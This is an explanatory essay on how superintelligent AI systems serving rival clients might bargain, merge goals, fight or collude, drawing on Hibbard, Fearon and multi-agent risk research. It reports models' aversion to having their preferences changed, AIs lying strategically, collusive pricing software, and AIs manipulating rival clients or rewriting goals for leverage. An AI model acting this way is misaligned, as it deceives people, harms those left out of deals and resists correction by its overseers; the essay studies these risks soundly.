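# Competition and bargaining between superintelligent AI systems that serve different people

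## What would it mean for rival AI systems to agree on one goal?

A superintelligent system is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. A system's client is the person or group whose interests it exists to serve, such as a government, a company's shareholders or a single rich owner. If several superintelligent systems come to exist, they will probably not all have the same client. Clients already compete with one another, and systems that served them faithfully would continue that competition with far greater powers. One suggestion for avoiding the damage from this competition is that the systems agree to replace their separate goals with a single goal they all pursue.

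Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, made this suggestion in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he posted online in 2014. Most of the book is a mathematical account of how to design a powerful AI system that learns what people value and acts on it without harmful side effects. His main design gives weight to every person's values. The tenth chapter is about politics, which he expected to pose the greatest risks. He argued that people already use AI as a tool in military and economic competition, and that an AI system used this way will by definition choose actions that make one group win and another lose.

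### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard's argument, in section 10.4 of the book, starts from the possibility of several superintelligent systems, each working for different private or public interests. Because their clients differ, the systems may value the same outcomes differently. They may also see the world differently, since each may build a more detailed picture of the part its owner controls. Different values lead to competition. Hibbard thought the outcome would depend on the values of the people the systems serve but was otherwise very hard to predict, and that it could be very bad for at least some humans.

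A system that foresees such an outcome has a reason to cooperate even if it has no goodwill towards anyone else's clients, because cooperation may be the best way to protect its own. So the systems may decide to share their models of the world and negotiate one common utility function, a single statement of what counts as better and worse that all of them adopt in place of their own. Hibbard compared this to the ways people already cooperate through politics and trade.

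Hibbard gave the deal two paragraphs. He presented it as something the systems may choose, but described no procedure for negotiating it, no rule for dividing the gains and no means of enforcing it. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, he admitted that his book's technical chapters are only weakly connected to its chapter on politics, and added that "political issues are just difficult". He still expected a future with several systems whose utility functions conflict. He also expected intelligence to follow a power law, as the sizes of ships and buildings do, so that a few minds would be enormously more capable than the rest. If he was right about the power law, the negotiating systems may be very unequal.

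Hibbard supposed that competing companies or nations would each build their own system if they could not negotiate a shared one. The systems would then have to settle a disagreement that their owners could not. They might succeed, because a superintelligent system could predict the losses from a conflict more accurately than a government can and search through far more possible deals. But greater intelligence does not by itself make the owners' interests more compatible, and it can also help a system find more ways to win a conflict.

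### What a system wants and what it believes

Hibbard's proposal has two parts, shared models and a shared utility function. Both terms come from the theory of rational choice. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the system prefers. Those preferences need not be selfish, so a system's utility function can consist entirely of its clients' welfare. Hibbard's version for a privately owned system multiplies the value each owner places on an outcome by a weight for that owner, such as their share of the stock, and adds up the results. In the extreme case, one person has all the weight.

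Systems rarely know for certain what their actions will lead to, so they need a way to compare gambles. The standard method is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$, and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of that outcome if the system takes action $A$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a small example about a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry and free has utility 10. The walker who takes the umbrella gets 5 whatever the weather. The walker who leaves it at home expects

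$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4,$$

so taking the umbrella is the better choice.

The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three utilities become 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So a negotiator who knows only how the other side ranks the outcomes can't work out which gambles it would accept.

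The probabilities come from the system's environment model, its learned description of how the world works and what state it is in. In Hibbard's mathematics, the system acts, then receives an observation, and the history $h$ is the record of all actions and observations so far. The environment model gives the probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ of observing $o$ if the system takes action $a$ after history $h$. Hibbard's example is a self-driving car whose model includes the chance of seeing a certain diner on the right after it drives down a certain street. A system also needs a prior, the probabilities it starts with before seeing any evidence, and two systems with different priors can see the same evidence and still expect different things.

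Different beliefs can divide two systems as much as different values can. Suppose a second walker has the same utilities as the first but puts the chance of rain at 0.4. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 6, against 5 for taking it, so the second walker leaves it, unlike the first. If they shared one umbrella, they would disagree about whether to take it, even though they want the same thing. This is why it makes sense that Hibbard pairs a common utility function with a common environment model. If the systems agreed only on the utility function, they could go on disagreeing about what to do, each convinced that the other was undermining their shared goal.

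Hibbard thought it safe to assume that a real superintelligent system would have a utility function to negotiate over. In the interview with MIRI, he pointed out that a utility function can express any set of preferences that is complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the system can compare any two outcomes, and transitive if they do not run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A system that breaks either condition will sometimes be unable to decide. Hibbard's argument is mathematically correct, but it shows only that some function would describe the choices of a consistent system. To negotiate over that function, the system or somebody else would also have to be able to write it down. This may be very hard for a trained neural network, because its preferences are spread over a vast number of learned connections.

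Even two utility functions written out in full would not be on the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob. If utility measures Alice's preferences in her case and Bob's in his, nobody has preferences that span both, and there is no reason to assume that a 10 on her scale equals a 10 on his. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by a hundred would not change any of her choices. Anyone who wants to add her utilities to Bob's must first decide how to scale them relative to each other, and that decision favours one of them.

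### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Before Hibbard, the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote about AI systems combining their goals in a July 2008 message to SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) observed that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade with each other or merge. He wrote that two AIs would face the same choice, and that merging might suit them much better than it suits companies. By merging he meant something like building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of the two original utility functions, and giving it all their information and assets. He also suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Less than two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) questioned his proposal because he had found cases in which two rational AIs would both turn down such a merger.

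The word "merger" has since referred to two arrangements. In one, a single system replaces several others and pursues their common utility function. In the other, each system remains but rewrites itself to pursue that function. The later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* gives merging as an example of how AIs might coordinate more easily, and on a larger scale, than people can. It describes the idea as having been discussed "at least since 2009", though Dai's message is from 2008.

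A more colourful version, called a "value handshake", appeared in a 2018 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He imagined an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips meeting another, built by aliens, whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If both can predict a war well enough to agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning, they can avoid the waste of fighting by rewriting themselves into a successor whose goal is a 60 to 40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. The podcast version, released on 2 April (The Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2018), opens by presenting the essay as speculation about the nature of God, suited to April Fools' Day because one can always claim to be joking. It is a thought experiment, with no evidence that any AI system would behave this way.

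The paperclip AI and the pair in Dai's first message each bargain for their own goals, so a deal has to satisfy only the AIs that make it. Hibbard's systems bargain on behalf of people, who will have to live with the result even though they may not understand the negotiation and may not have been able to state their values precisely beforehand.

### Two countries and a river

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose two countries share a river that carries 100 units of water a year. System A serves one country and system B serves the other. Each system tries to get as much water as possible for its own country. Every unit is worth the same to whichever country gets it, so moving a unit across the border changes who benefits but not the total benefit. Equal worth is a simplifying assumption, and the problem of Alice and Bob shows how strong that assumption is.

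An outcome is Pareto optimal if no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Suppose each country takes 45 units of water and the last ten flow unused into the sea. This is not Pareto optimal, because either country could have the ten units without taking any from the other. Splits of 50 and 50, 90 and 10, and even 100 and 0 are all Pareto optimal. The standard rules out waste but not unfairness, so many deals meet it, and it gives A and B no way to choose among them.

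The terms each side would accept depend on what it expects to get without a deal, which is called the disagreement point. If the talks fail, the countries may build dams and pumps against each other, or fight, and lose part of the river's benefit. A bargain is possible because both would suffer this loss. Systems A and B will each compare any offer with what their own country could expect to have left if the talks failed.

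A common utility function for A and B would rank every possible use of the river on one scale, and both systems would then work towards the highest-ranked use. Hibbard's proposal leaves open whether they could find such a function. They would have to agree on how much water there is and what would happen without a deal. They would then have to agree on how to divide the water, when every unit one country gains is lost to the other.

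The deal also might not hold. System A might sign when the two sides are evenly matched and find ten years later that it could take the whole river. Economists call it a commitment problem when a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. The other side may refuse to sign if it expects this.

The deal might not serve the countries, because the systems would negotiate it and system A's goals may not quite match its country's. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its clients do not share, could negotiate an excellent deal for itself and honor it. Hibbard also warned that private systems would endanger people other than their owners. A third country further down the river, with no system of its own, would have no one representing it in the talks.

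## Why would systems that serve different people want and believe different things?

In Hibbard's design, a superintelligent system learns what people value by building a detailed model of each person and having the simulated person rate possible futures from 0 to 1. Two systems could arrive at the same ratings for everyone and still want opposite things, because somebody has to decide whose ratings count and by how much, and that decision could differ between the systems.

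### Whose ratings count

Hibbard gave two formulas for this. His main design gives every human the same weight. In simplified notation, $D$ is the set of all people, $|D|$ is how many there are, and $u_d$ is person $d$'s rating of a future. The value of that future to the system is

$$U_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f(u_d).$$

The function $f$ favours the worst off. It rises steeply for low ratings and more gently for high ones, so raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds more to the score than raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9. Hibbard compared it to progressive taxation. He also considered a stronger rule, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, that would count only the lowest rating. He rejected it partly because even the most progressive societies help people other than their least contented members. Another problem was that a single person whom nothing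 could satisfy might leave the system with no way to improve its score.

The other formula is the one for a privately owned system. Here $D$ may include only the owners, and $c(d)$ is the weight for owner $d$, such as their share of the stock:

$$U_{\text{owners}} = \sum_{d \in D} c(d)\,u_d, \qquad \sum_{d \in D} c(d) = 1.$$

People who own nothing have no weight, and there is no correction for the worst off.

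Suppose a company owns a dam, and its system must choose whether to sell as much electricity as possible, release the water to irrigate farms, or compromise between the two. Rosa holds 80 per cent of the shares and Tom holds 20 per cent. Ines farms downstream and owns no shares. The last two columns show the value of each plan under the two formulas, where $f$ is the square root.

| Plan | Rosa's rating | Tom's rating | Ines's rating | Equal weights | Weights by shares |
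|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell electricity | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Compromise | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Irrigate farms | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

For selling electricity, the equal-weights formula gives $(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63$, and the ownership formula gives $0.8 \times 1.00 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.93$. The plan ranks last when the weights are equal and first when they follow ownership shares. A plain average of the three ratings would put selling electricity (0.55) ahead of the compromise (0.50), but the square-root correction reverses that order because Ines's rating is so low.

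The two formulas use the same ratings, so better information about Rosa, Tom and Ines would not settle the disagreement. Two private systems can disagree in the same way. If Ines had her own system, it would also use the ownership formula, and would value irrigation at 1.00 and selling electricity at 0.01.

Hibbard uses the limits of 0 and 1 to get around the problem of Alice and Bob, whose utilities had no common scale. A system that refused to add different people's ratings could follow only one person's values, which would make that person a dictator. He likened the limits to "one person, one vote", since nobody can add more than 1 or less than 0. They don't quite give everyone equal influence, though, because a person who rates every small inconvenience near 0 will sway the total more than someone who keeps to the middle of the scale.

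### Data, priors and concepts

The systems' environment models may differ as well. In Hibbard's mathematics, a system has a set $Q$ of candidate models and picks the one with the highest value of

$$P(h \mid q) \times \text{prior}(q).$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability of the system's history $h$ if candidate $q$ is correct, and $\text{prior}(q)$ is the candidate's prior probability. Two systems can therefore end up with different models because they have different data, priors or candidates.

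Some differences in belief come from differences in data, which is why Hibbard expected each system to know its owner's part of the world best. If system A has gauges along the upper river and system B has sensors in the fields below, each will know things that the other doesn't. Pooling the measurements would remove this difference, and some of it might disappear even without cooperation. Hibbard expected a system with only a few clients to watch everyone else as well, because knowing about other people would help it serve its clients. But owners will try hardest to hide information that would weaken their position if others knew it, such as how little water they have in reserve.

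Differences in priors shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose A starts 90 per cent sure that the river is drying up, while B starts 90 per cent sure that it is stable. A dry year is twice as likely if the river is drying up. After three dry years, B compares $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for a stable river with $0.1 \times 2^3 = 0.8$ for a drying one, so it keeps its original model. A fourth dry year raises the second number to 1.6, and B switches to A's model.

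This works only if B initially gave the drying model some chance. If B's prior for that model was zero, the product stays at zero however many dry years follow. Evidence must also keep arriving. B can measure rainfall every year, but nobody can observe the outcomes of a hundred wars between superintelligent systems. The systems' expectations about such a war would help set their disagreement point, so their priors may matter most on a question central to the bargain.

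The set of candidates determines which concepts a system can use. Suppose all of A's candidates describe the river only by its volume of water, while some of B's also include salt. A could collect data for a century and still find only the best model without salt. It would treat crop failures caused by salt as bad luck. A might learn from the data that all its candidates predict poorly, but to do better it would have to come up with the missing concept.

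More evidence would remove disagreements that come from different data, if both systems can get it, and would gradually reduce many that come from different priors. It would not by itself remove a difference in concepts. Researchers can't yet test whether superintelligent systems built by different people would learn similar concepts, but they can test this in existing neural networks.

### Do neural networks learn the same concepts?

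A neural network turns each picture or sentence it processes into a long list of numbers called a representation. The network treats two inputs as similar if their lists are similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

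Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by checking whether the same pictures were nearest neighbours in each model's representation. A score of 1 would mean that two models had identical neighbours for every picture, and 0 would mean no overlap. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score only reached 0.16.

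Huh and colleagues suggested that models converge because there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few well, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. If this is right, two superintelligent systems with very broad abilities might end up with similar concepts even if their builders never spoke to each other. But they also accepted that two models cannot converge fully if they have access to fundamentally different information. Their mathematical argument requires that every way of observing an event preserve all the information about it, and this condition would not hold if one system had a private network of sensors on its side of a border.

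Two studies from 2026 found the evidence weaker than it had looked. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Bigger networks tend to use longer lists of numbers for their representations, which can raise the score even when the representations are unrelated. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a high score.

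Gröger and colleagues measured the effect of chance by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then recalculating the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. Correcting for chance lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall structure, but left it at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that the networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent them.

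Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the nearest-neighbour result. The original test used only 1,024 captioned pictures. In such a small set, two models may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car because there are few other cars. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. With more to choose from, a vision model might find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

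Agreement fell much less between models with the same kind of input. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets. In a separate test on captions of pictures from the same category, six language models ranked the similarities between captions almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

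This suggests that the concepts of Hibbard's systems would depend more on their data than on who builds them. Two systems may well have nearly the same concepts if they learn from the same sources, but may share only the broad outlines if they depend on different sensors. Today's language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so their close agreement may overstate how alike systems with large private sources would be. Systems with similar concepts can also make different forecasts, just as two biologists can classify every bird in a forest the same way and still disagree about which species will die out.

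### Do their values converge?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence in values. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for the utility function that best fitted each model's answers. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An outsider may therefore be able to estimate a neural network's utility function from its choices, without finding it among the network's connections.

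Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utility functions. They suspected that this was because the models had learned from much of the same text. Most of the models also had similar preferences on 150 proposals for US government policy, and leaned left. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas, also reported that models' values were becoming more uniform, although it relied on forced choices by a limited set of models.

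If that trend continued, rival superintelligent systems might agree about most things and have little left to negotiate. Other studies suggest the agreement is only partial. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people around the world. The models clustered together at the edge of the range of human values. Most were further from the country most similar to them than any two countries were from each other.

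The models within that cluster still differed. Doubao 1.5 had a distance score of 0.536 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a score of 1.505, compared with a global human baseline of 0.527. Zhang and colleagues also found that models given identical prompts often expressed quite different views.

Differences show up most clearly when a model has to give up one value for another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 such choices. Models from different developers had systematically different priorities, even though the developers had similar training objectives. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to violate their developers' written rules. The researchers traced this to rules that were contradictory or too vague. Negotiation consists largely of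 trade-offs between values, so two systems that share a general outlook could still fail to agree on the details.

The developer's country seems to matter as well. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared the moral judgements a range of models made when describing prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The judgements differed between models from different parts of the world, but also among American models, among Chinese models, and even between one model's answers in different languages. This fits the idea that developers pass on their worldview, but differences in training text could produce some of the same pattern without anyone intending it.

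### Why loyalties would remain different

None of these experiments measured loyalty, because the models answered as general assistants and nobody had assigned them a client whose interests they should put first. Two lawyers may have gone to the same university and vote for the same party, but they will still argue against each other in court if they represent opposite sides. Similarly, the dam company and Ines could each run a copy of the same model. The copies would start with identical concepts and general values, but they would still recommend different plans if each considered only its own client's interests.

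Owners can also make a model's values more like their own. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on models' values and personalities, reports that a prompt describing a particular kind of person can change the values a model expresses. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated using US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. A company could presumably try the same method with its shareholders' preferences.

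There is also some evidence that systems serving different people might want similar things. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed. If far more capable systems acted on such an aversion, the training text they share might shape their goals more than their owners could. The systems might then agree with each other easily but want something that none of their clients wanted. So far the aversion has appeared only in answers to hypothetical questions, and Mazeika and colleagues did not take it as a sign that current models actively resist retraining.

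If owners do keep control, the systems' differences in whom they serve will probably outlast most of their disagreements about facts. In Hibbard's design, people's values are among the facts that a system learns. With enough evidence, the company's system and Ines's system would probably agree on how Ines would rate each plan for the dam. But evidence about Ines would never lead the company's system to give her rating any weight, because the owners set the weights when they decide whom the system should serve.

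## How could competition between such systems harm people?

Two systems that faithfully serve different clients can still end up in a fight that leaves both sets of clients worse off. Suppose systems A and B fight over the river instead of dividing it. The damage to dams and canals wastes 20 of the 100 units of water each year, and the winner takes the remaining 80. Both systems estimate that A has a 0.6 chance of winning. A's expected share from a fight is $0.6 \times 80 = 48$ units, and B's is $0.4 \times 80 = 32$.

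If a deal gives A $x$ units, B gets $100 - x$. A prefers the deal to fighting if $x$ is more than 48, and B prefers it if $100 - x$ is more than 32, so $x$ must be less than 68. Any split that gives A between 48 and 68 units is therefore better for both than fighting. The range is 20 units wide because fighting would waste 20 units of water. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would shift to between 72 and 92 but stay the same width. As long as fighting wastes something and both sides agree on the odds, there is a deal that both should prefer to fighting.

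### Why rational rivals still fight

Governments could make similar calculations, yet they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from agreeing on a less destructive bargain. He identified essentially two causes, private information and commitment problems. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but found this explanation less convincing.

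To see how private information can cause a war, suppose A may have a secret weapon that would raise its chance of winning to 0.9. B thinks there is a one in four chance that A has it, and can make only one offer. An offer of 72 units would satisfy A even with the weapon, and would leave B with 28. An offer of 48 would satisfy A only without the weapon. B would then keep 52 units, but if A has the weapon it will fight, and B can expect only 8. On average, the low offer gives B

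$$0.75 \times 52 + 0.25 \times 8 = 41.$$

This is more than 28, so B makes the low offer and accepts a one in four chance of war. If A has the weapon, it could try to prevent the war by saying so. But A would have reason to say the same even if it had no weapon, to get 72 units instead of 48, so B can't rely on what A says.

Greater intelligence may not solve this problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues pointed out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that such bargains fail because of the negotiators' incentives, not a lack of ability. AI systems may be better able than people to prove their claims, for example by letting a rival inspect their code, but a system may not want to be that transparent.

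*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will destroy the castle if he knows it is weak, leave it alone if he knows it is strong, and only raid the fields if he is unsure. If the AI is unable to lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AI will lose it half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker is always unsure and always raids the fields. The AI is better off being known to be able to lie if losing the castle is more than twice as bad for it as a raid.

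A commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side has secrets, because a side that expects the other to break a deal later may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

The post agreed with Fearon that indivisible stakes are a weaker explanation for war, partly because rivals can draw lots. Suppose the whole river had to go to one country. A lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance would be worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than fighting. But if A lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 48 units from a fight. The lottery works only if the loser will honour the result, which is another commitment problem.

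*The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, adds that rivals can also go to war because keeping the peace uses up resources. If A and B had to spend 30 units of water a year guarding the river against each other, they would lose less water by fighting a war that wasted 20 units and ended the rivalry.

Superintelligent systems might also rewrite their own preferences, which governments can't do. Miller and colleagues described two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one agent visibly changed itself so that it would find anything less than $80 unbearable, the other would probably let it have $80. If both made this change, no split would satisfy them and both would get nothing. Systems A and B could cause a war in the same way, although any split between 48 and 68 would have been better for both countries.

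### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divided the ways groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when systems with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when systems with different goals reach an outcome that is not Pareto optimal, meaning that another outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. War is an extreme case, but the term also covers lawsuits and overfished lakes. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually in secret and at someone else's expense.

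Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Both copies had the goal of clearing the road, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40.

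Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they come from the systems' goals. Advanced systems could help people settle disputes by finding compromises and checking that everyone keeps to them, but the systems might have more complicated disputes of their own. Language models have already shown a tendency to escalate in simulated military crises.

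Collusion has probably already cost people money. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues report that this raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and they take the evidence as a strong sign of collusion. The developers need not have intended it, because pricing software can learn on its own that colluding is profitable.

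A common utility function would prevent conflict between Hibbard's systems by making them cooperate. That cooperation could look a lot like the petrol stations' pricing to the people the function left out.

### Harm to people outside the contest

The competition could start harming people before anyone has built a superintelligent system. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend a year testing their system for safety. If one releases first, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If they release together, they gain 5 each. Each developer that skips the tests adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident in which both would lose 20. The table shows what a developer can expect, depending on what its rival does.

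| Developer's choice | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 5 | −2 |
| Skip tests | 8 | 1 |

Each developer does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and get 1 each instead of 5. Hammond and colleagues call a situation like this a social dilemma. The table also leaves out the harm the accident would do to everyone else. A law that made developers pay for more of that harm could change their choices. If the accident cost each developer 60 instead of 20, testing would be better whatever the rival did. Without such a law, developers racing each other could give clients poorly tested systems, and a misaligned system might not be negotiating for its clients at all.

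Competition also gives each system a reason to spy on people who are not its clients. B risked a war because it didn't know whether A had the secret weapon. B could learn something by watching the engineers who might have built the weapon, and A could watch households in B's country to learn how much hardship the country would bear. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could also uncover private information for use in extortion. Miller and colleagues suggested that an AI could protect itself from blackmail by changing its utility function so that it would hate giving in, but people can't defend themselves this way.

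Manipulating a rival system's clients might take fewer resources than fighting the rival. In Hibbard's design, a system learns its goals from the people it serves, so A could weaken B's demands by changing what B's clients want. If A persuaded B's farmers to prefer factory work, B would bargain for less water. No system has yet done anything like this, but Hammond and colleagues describe a trading program, trained only to make a profit, that learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark.

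Other people could be harmed without being targets. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town, lets its user choose one later and cancels the rest. The user gains a little convenience, but the restaurants and other diners are worse off. On the river, the third country could lose whether A and B fight or make a deal. A war might destroy the dams that protect it from floods, while a deal might give A and B all 100 units of water and leave it with none. The calculation that a split between 48 and 68 is better than war leaves out both losses, because it counts only the water A and B receive.

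### Giving up the goal to survive

A system that can rewrite its preferences to get a better deal might eventually lose the goal it was bargaining for. Miller and colleagues argued that an AI would change its utility function only if it expected the change to help it achieve its current goal. An AI could expect this if it cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. The deal between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs in Scott Alexander's essay is an example.

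In what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment, such changes would not stop until the original goal had almost disappeared. They define this environment by four conditions:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours will die.
- Every AI has access to the same technology.
- The AIs do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

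Suppose an AI devotes part of its utility function to influencing other AIs, for example by making it a more trustworthy ally, and the rest to its other goals. If devoting a larger share to influence brings in more resources, an AI that devotes 50% will lose out to one that devotes 60%, which will lose out to one that devotes 70%, and so on until the share is close to 100%. Miller and colleagues compared this to perfect competition in economics, which eventually reduces every firm's profits to zero. If the AI served a country, the goals it gave up would include its concern for the people there.

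An AI could also lose its original goal through deals it willingly accepts. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that have agreed to value both objects equally. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. After two voluntary changes, the paperclip maximiser opposes its original goal. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was bad for paperclips, but its ally could then have trusted it less.

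This argument depends on its four conditions. If Hibbard was right that a few minds will be enormously more capable than the rest, the strongest systems could keep their goals despite the competition. The fourth condition would also fail under his proposed bargain, because the systems would be coordinating. Miller and colleagues accept that AIs might agree to limit $p$, but think each would be tempted to cheat in ways that only one neighbour could see.

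### Economies that leave people out

People could also lose out because capable AIs have no use for them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which each agent, human or AI, always divides its spending in the same proportions. The total amount of money is fixed, and each agent tries to maximise its long-run utility.

In the version with two agents, agent 1 spends a share $s$ of its money on agent 2's products and the rest on its own. Agent 2 spends a share $t$ on agent 1's products. In the long run, agent 1 holds a fraction $t/(s+t)$ of all the money. Each unit of money gives it utility $a$ if it buys its own products and $b$ if it buys agent 2's, so its long-run utility is

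$$V_1 = \frac{t}{s+t}\,\bigl[s\,b + (1-s)\,a\bigr].$$

Suppose agent 2 spends everything on agent 1's products, so $t = 1$, and that $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$. If agent 1 also spends everything on agent 2's products, it holds half the money and gets $1.5/2 = 0.75$. If it buys only its own products, it eventually holds all the money and gets 1. Agent 1 therefore does better by not buying agent 2's products, even though they are 50 per cent better value. Cai and colleagues proved that trade can be stable in this version only if it at least doubles what each agent gets for its money.

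They then considered two powerful AIs and two people, and assumed that any buyer gets more for its money from either AI than from either person. An AI would never buy from a person, because it could get more by buying from itself and would also keep the money. A person who bought from an AI would therefore never get that money back, and would eventually run out. The only stable result is that the AIs trade only with each other or themselves, and the people do the same.

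People in this model end up no poorer than they would be without the AIs, but they gain nothing from them. Real people might be worse off, because the model leaves out competition for land, energy and water. The model also makes trade harder than it would normally be by assuming that each unit of money always buys the same utility from a given seller, so people cannot win customers by lowering their prices. Economists usually expect trade to benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to make. Cai and colleagues left a growing money supply and shorter-term benefits to future work.

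### Could competition protect people?

So far competition has looked like a threat, but it can also protect people, because a customer with several providers does not have to depend on one bad one. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, gave this idea a mathematical form. A user, Alice, must choose an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $y$. Several AI providers have information that could help her, but each has its own utility function $U_i$ and may try to steer her choice. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions comes close to Alice's own, $u_A$:

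$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

The weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to 1, $c$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed. No single provider has to share Alice's goals. In one example, a doctor consults medical AIs that care about the patient but also favour the drugs of the companies behind them. If two companies each gain from a prescription exactly what the other loses, their biases cancel out and the average reflects only the patient's health.

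Collina and colleagues proved that Alice will then do almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider, losing at most $2\varepsilon$. The proof applies to any equilibrium, where no provider could gain by changing only its own behaviour. It also assumes that if one provider switched to giving Alice the best possible help, she would make the same choices whichever provider it was. At equilibrium no provider would gain from that switch, so each must already be doing at least as well as it would if Alice had that help, and so must their weighted average. That average is within $\varepsilon$ of Alice's utility (apart from the constant), so Alice must be doing nearly as well too. In another version, Alice tests every provider and uses only the best one, and she gets the same guarantee without the assumption about her choices.

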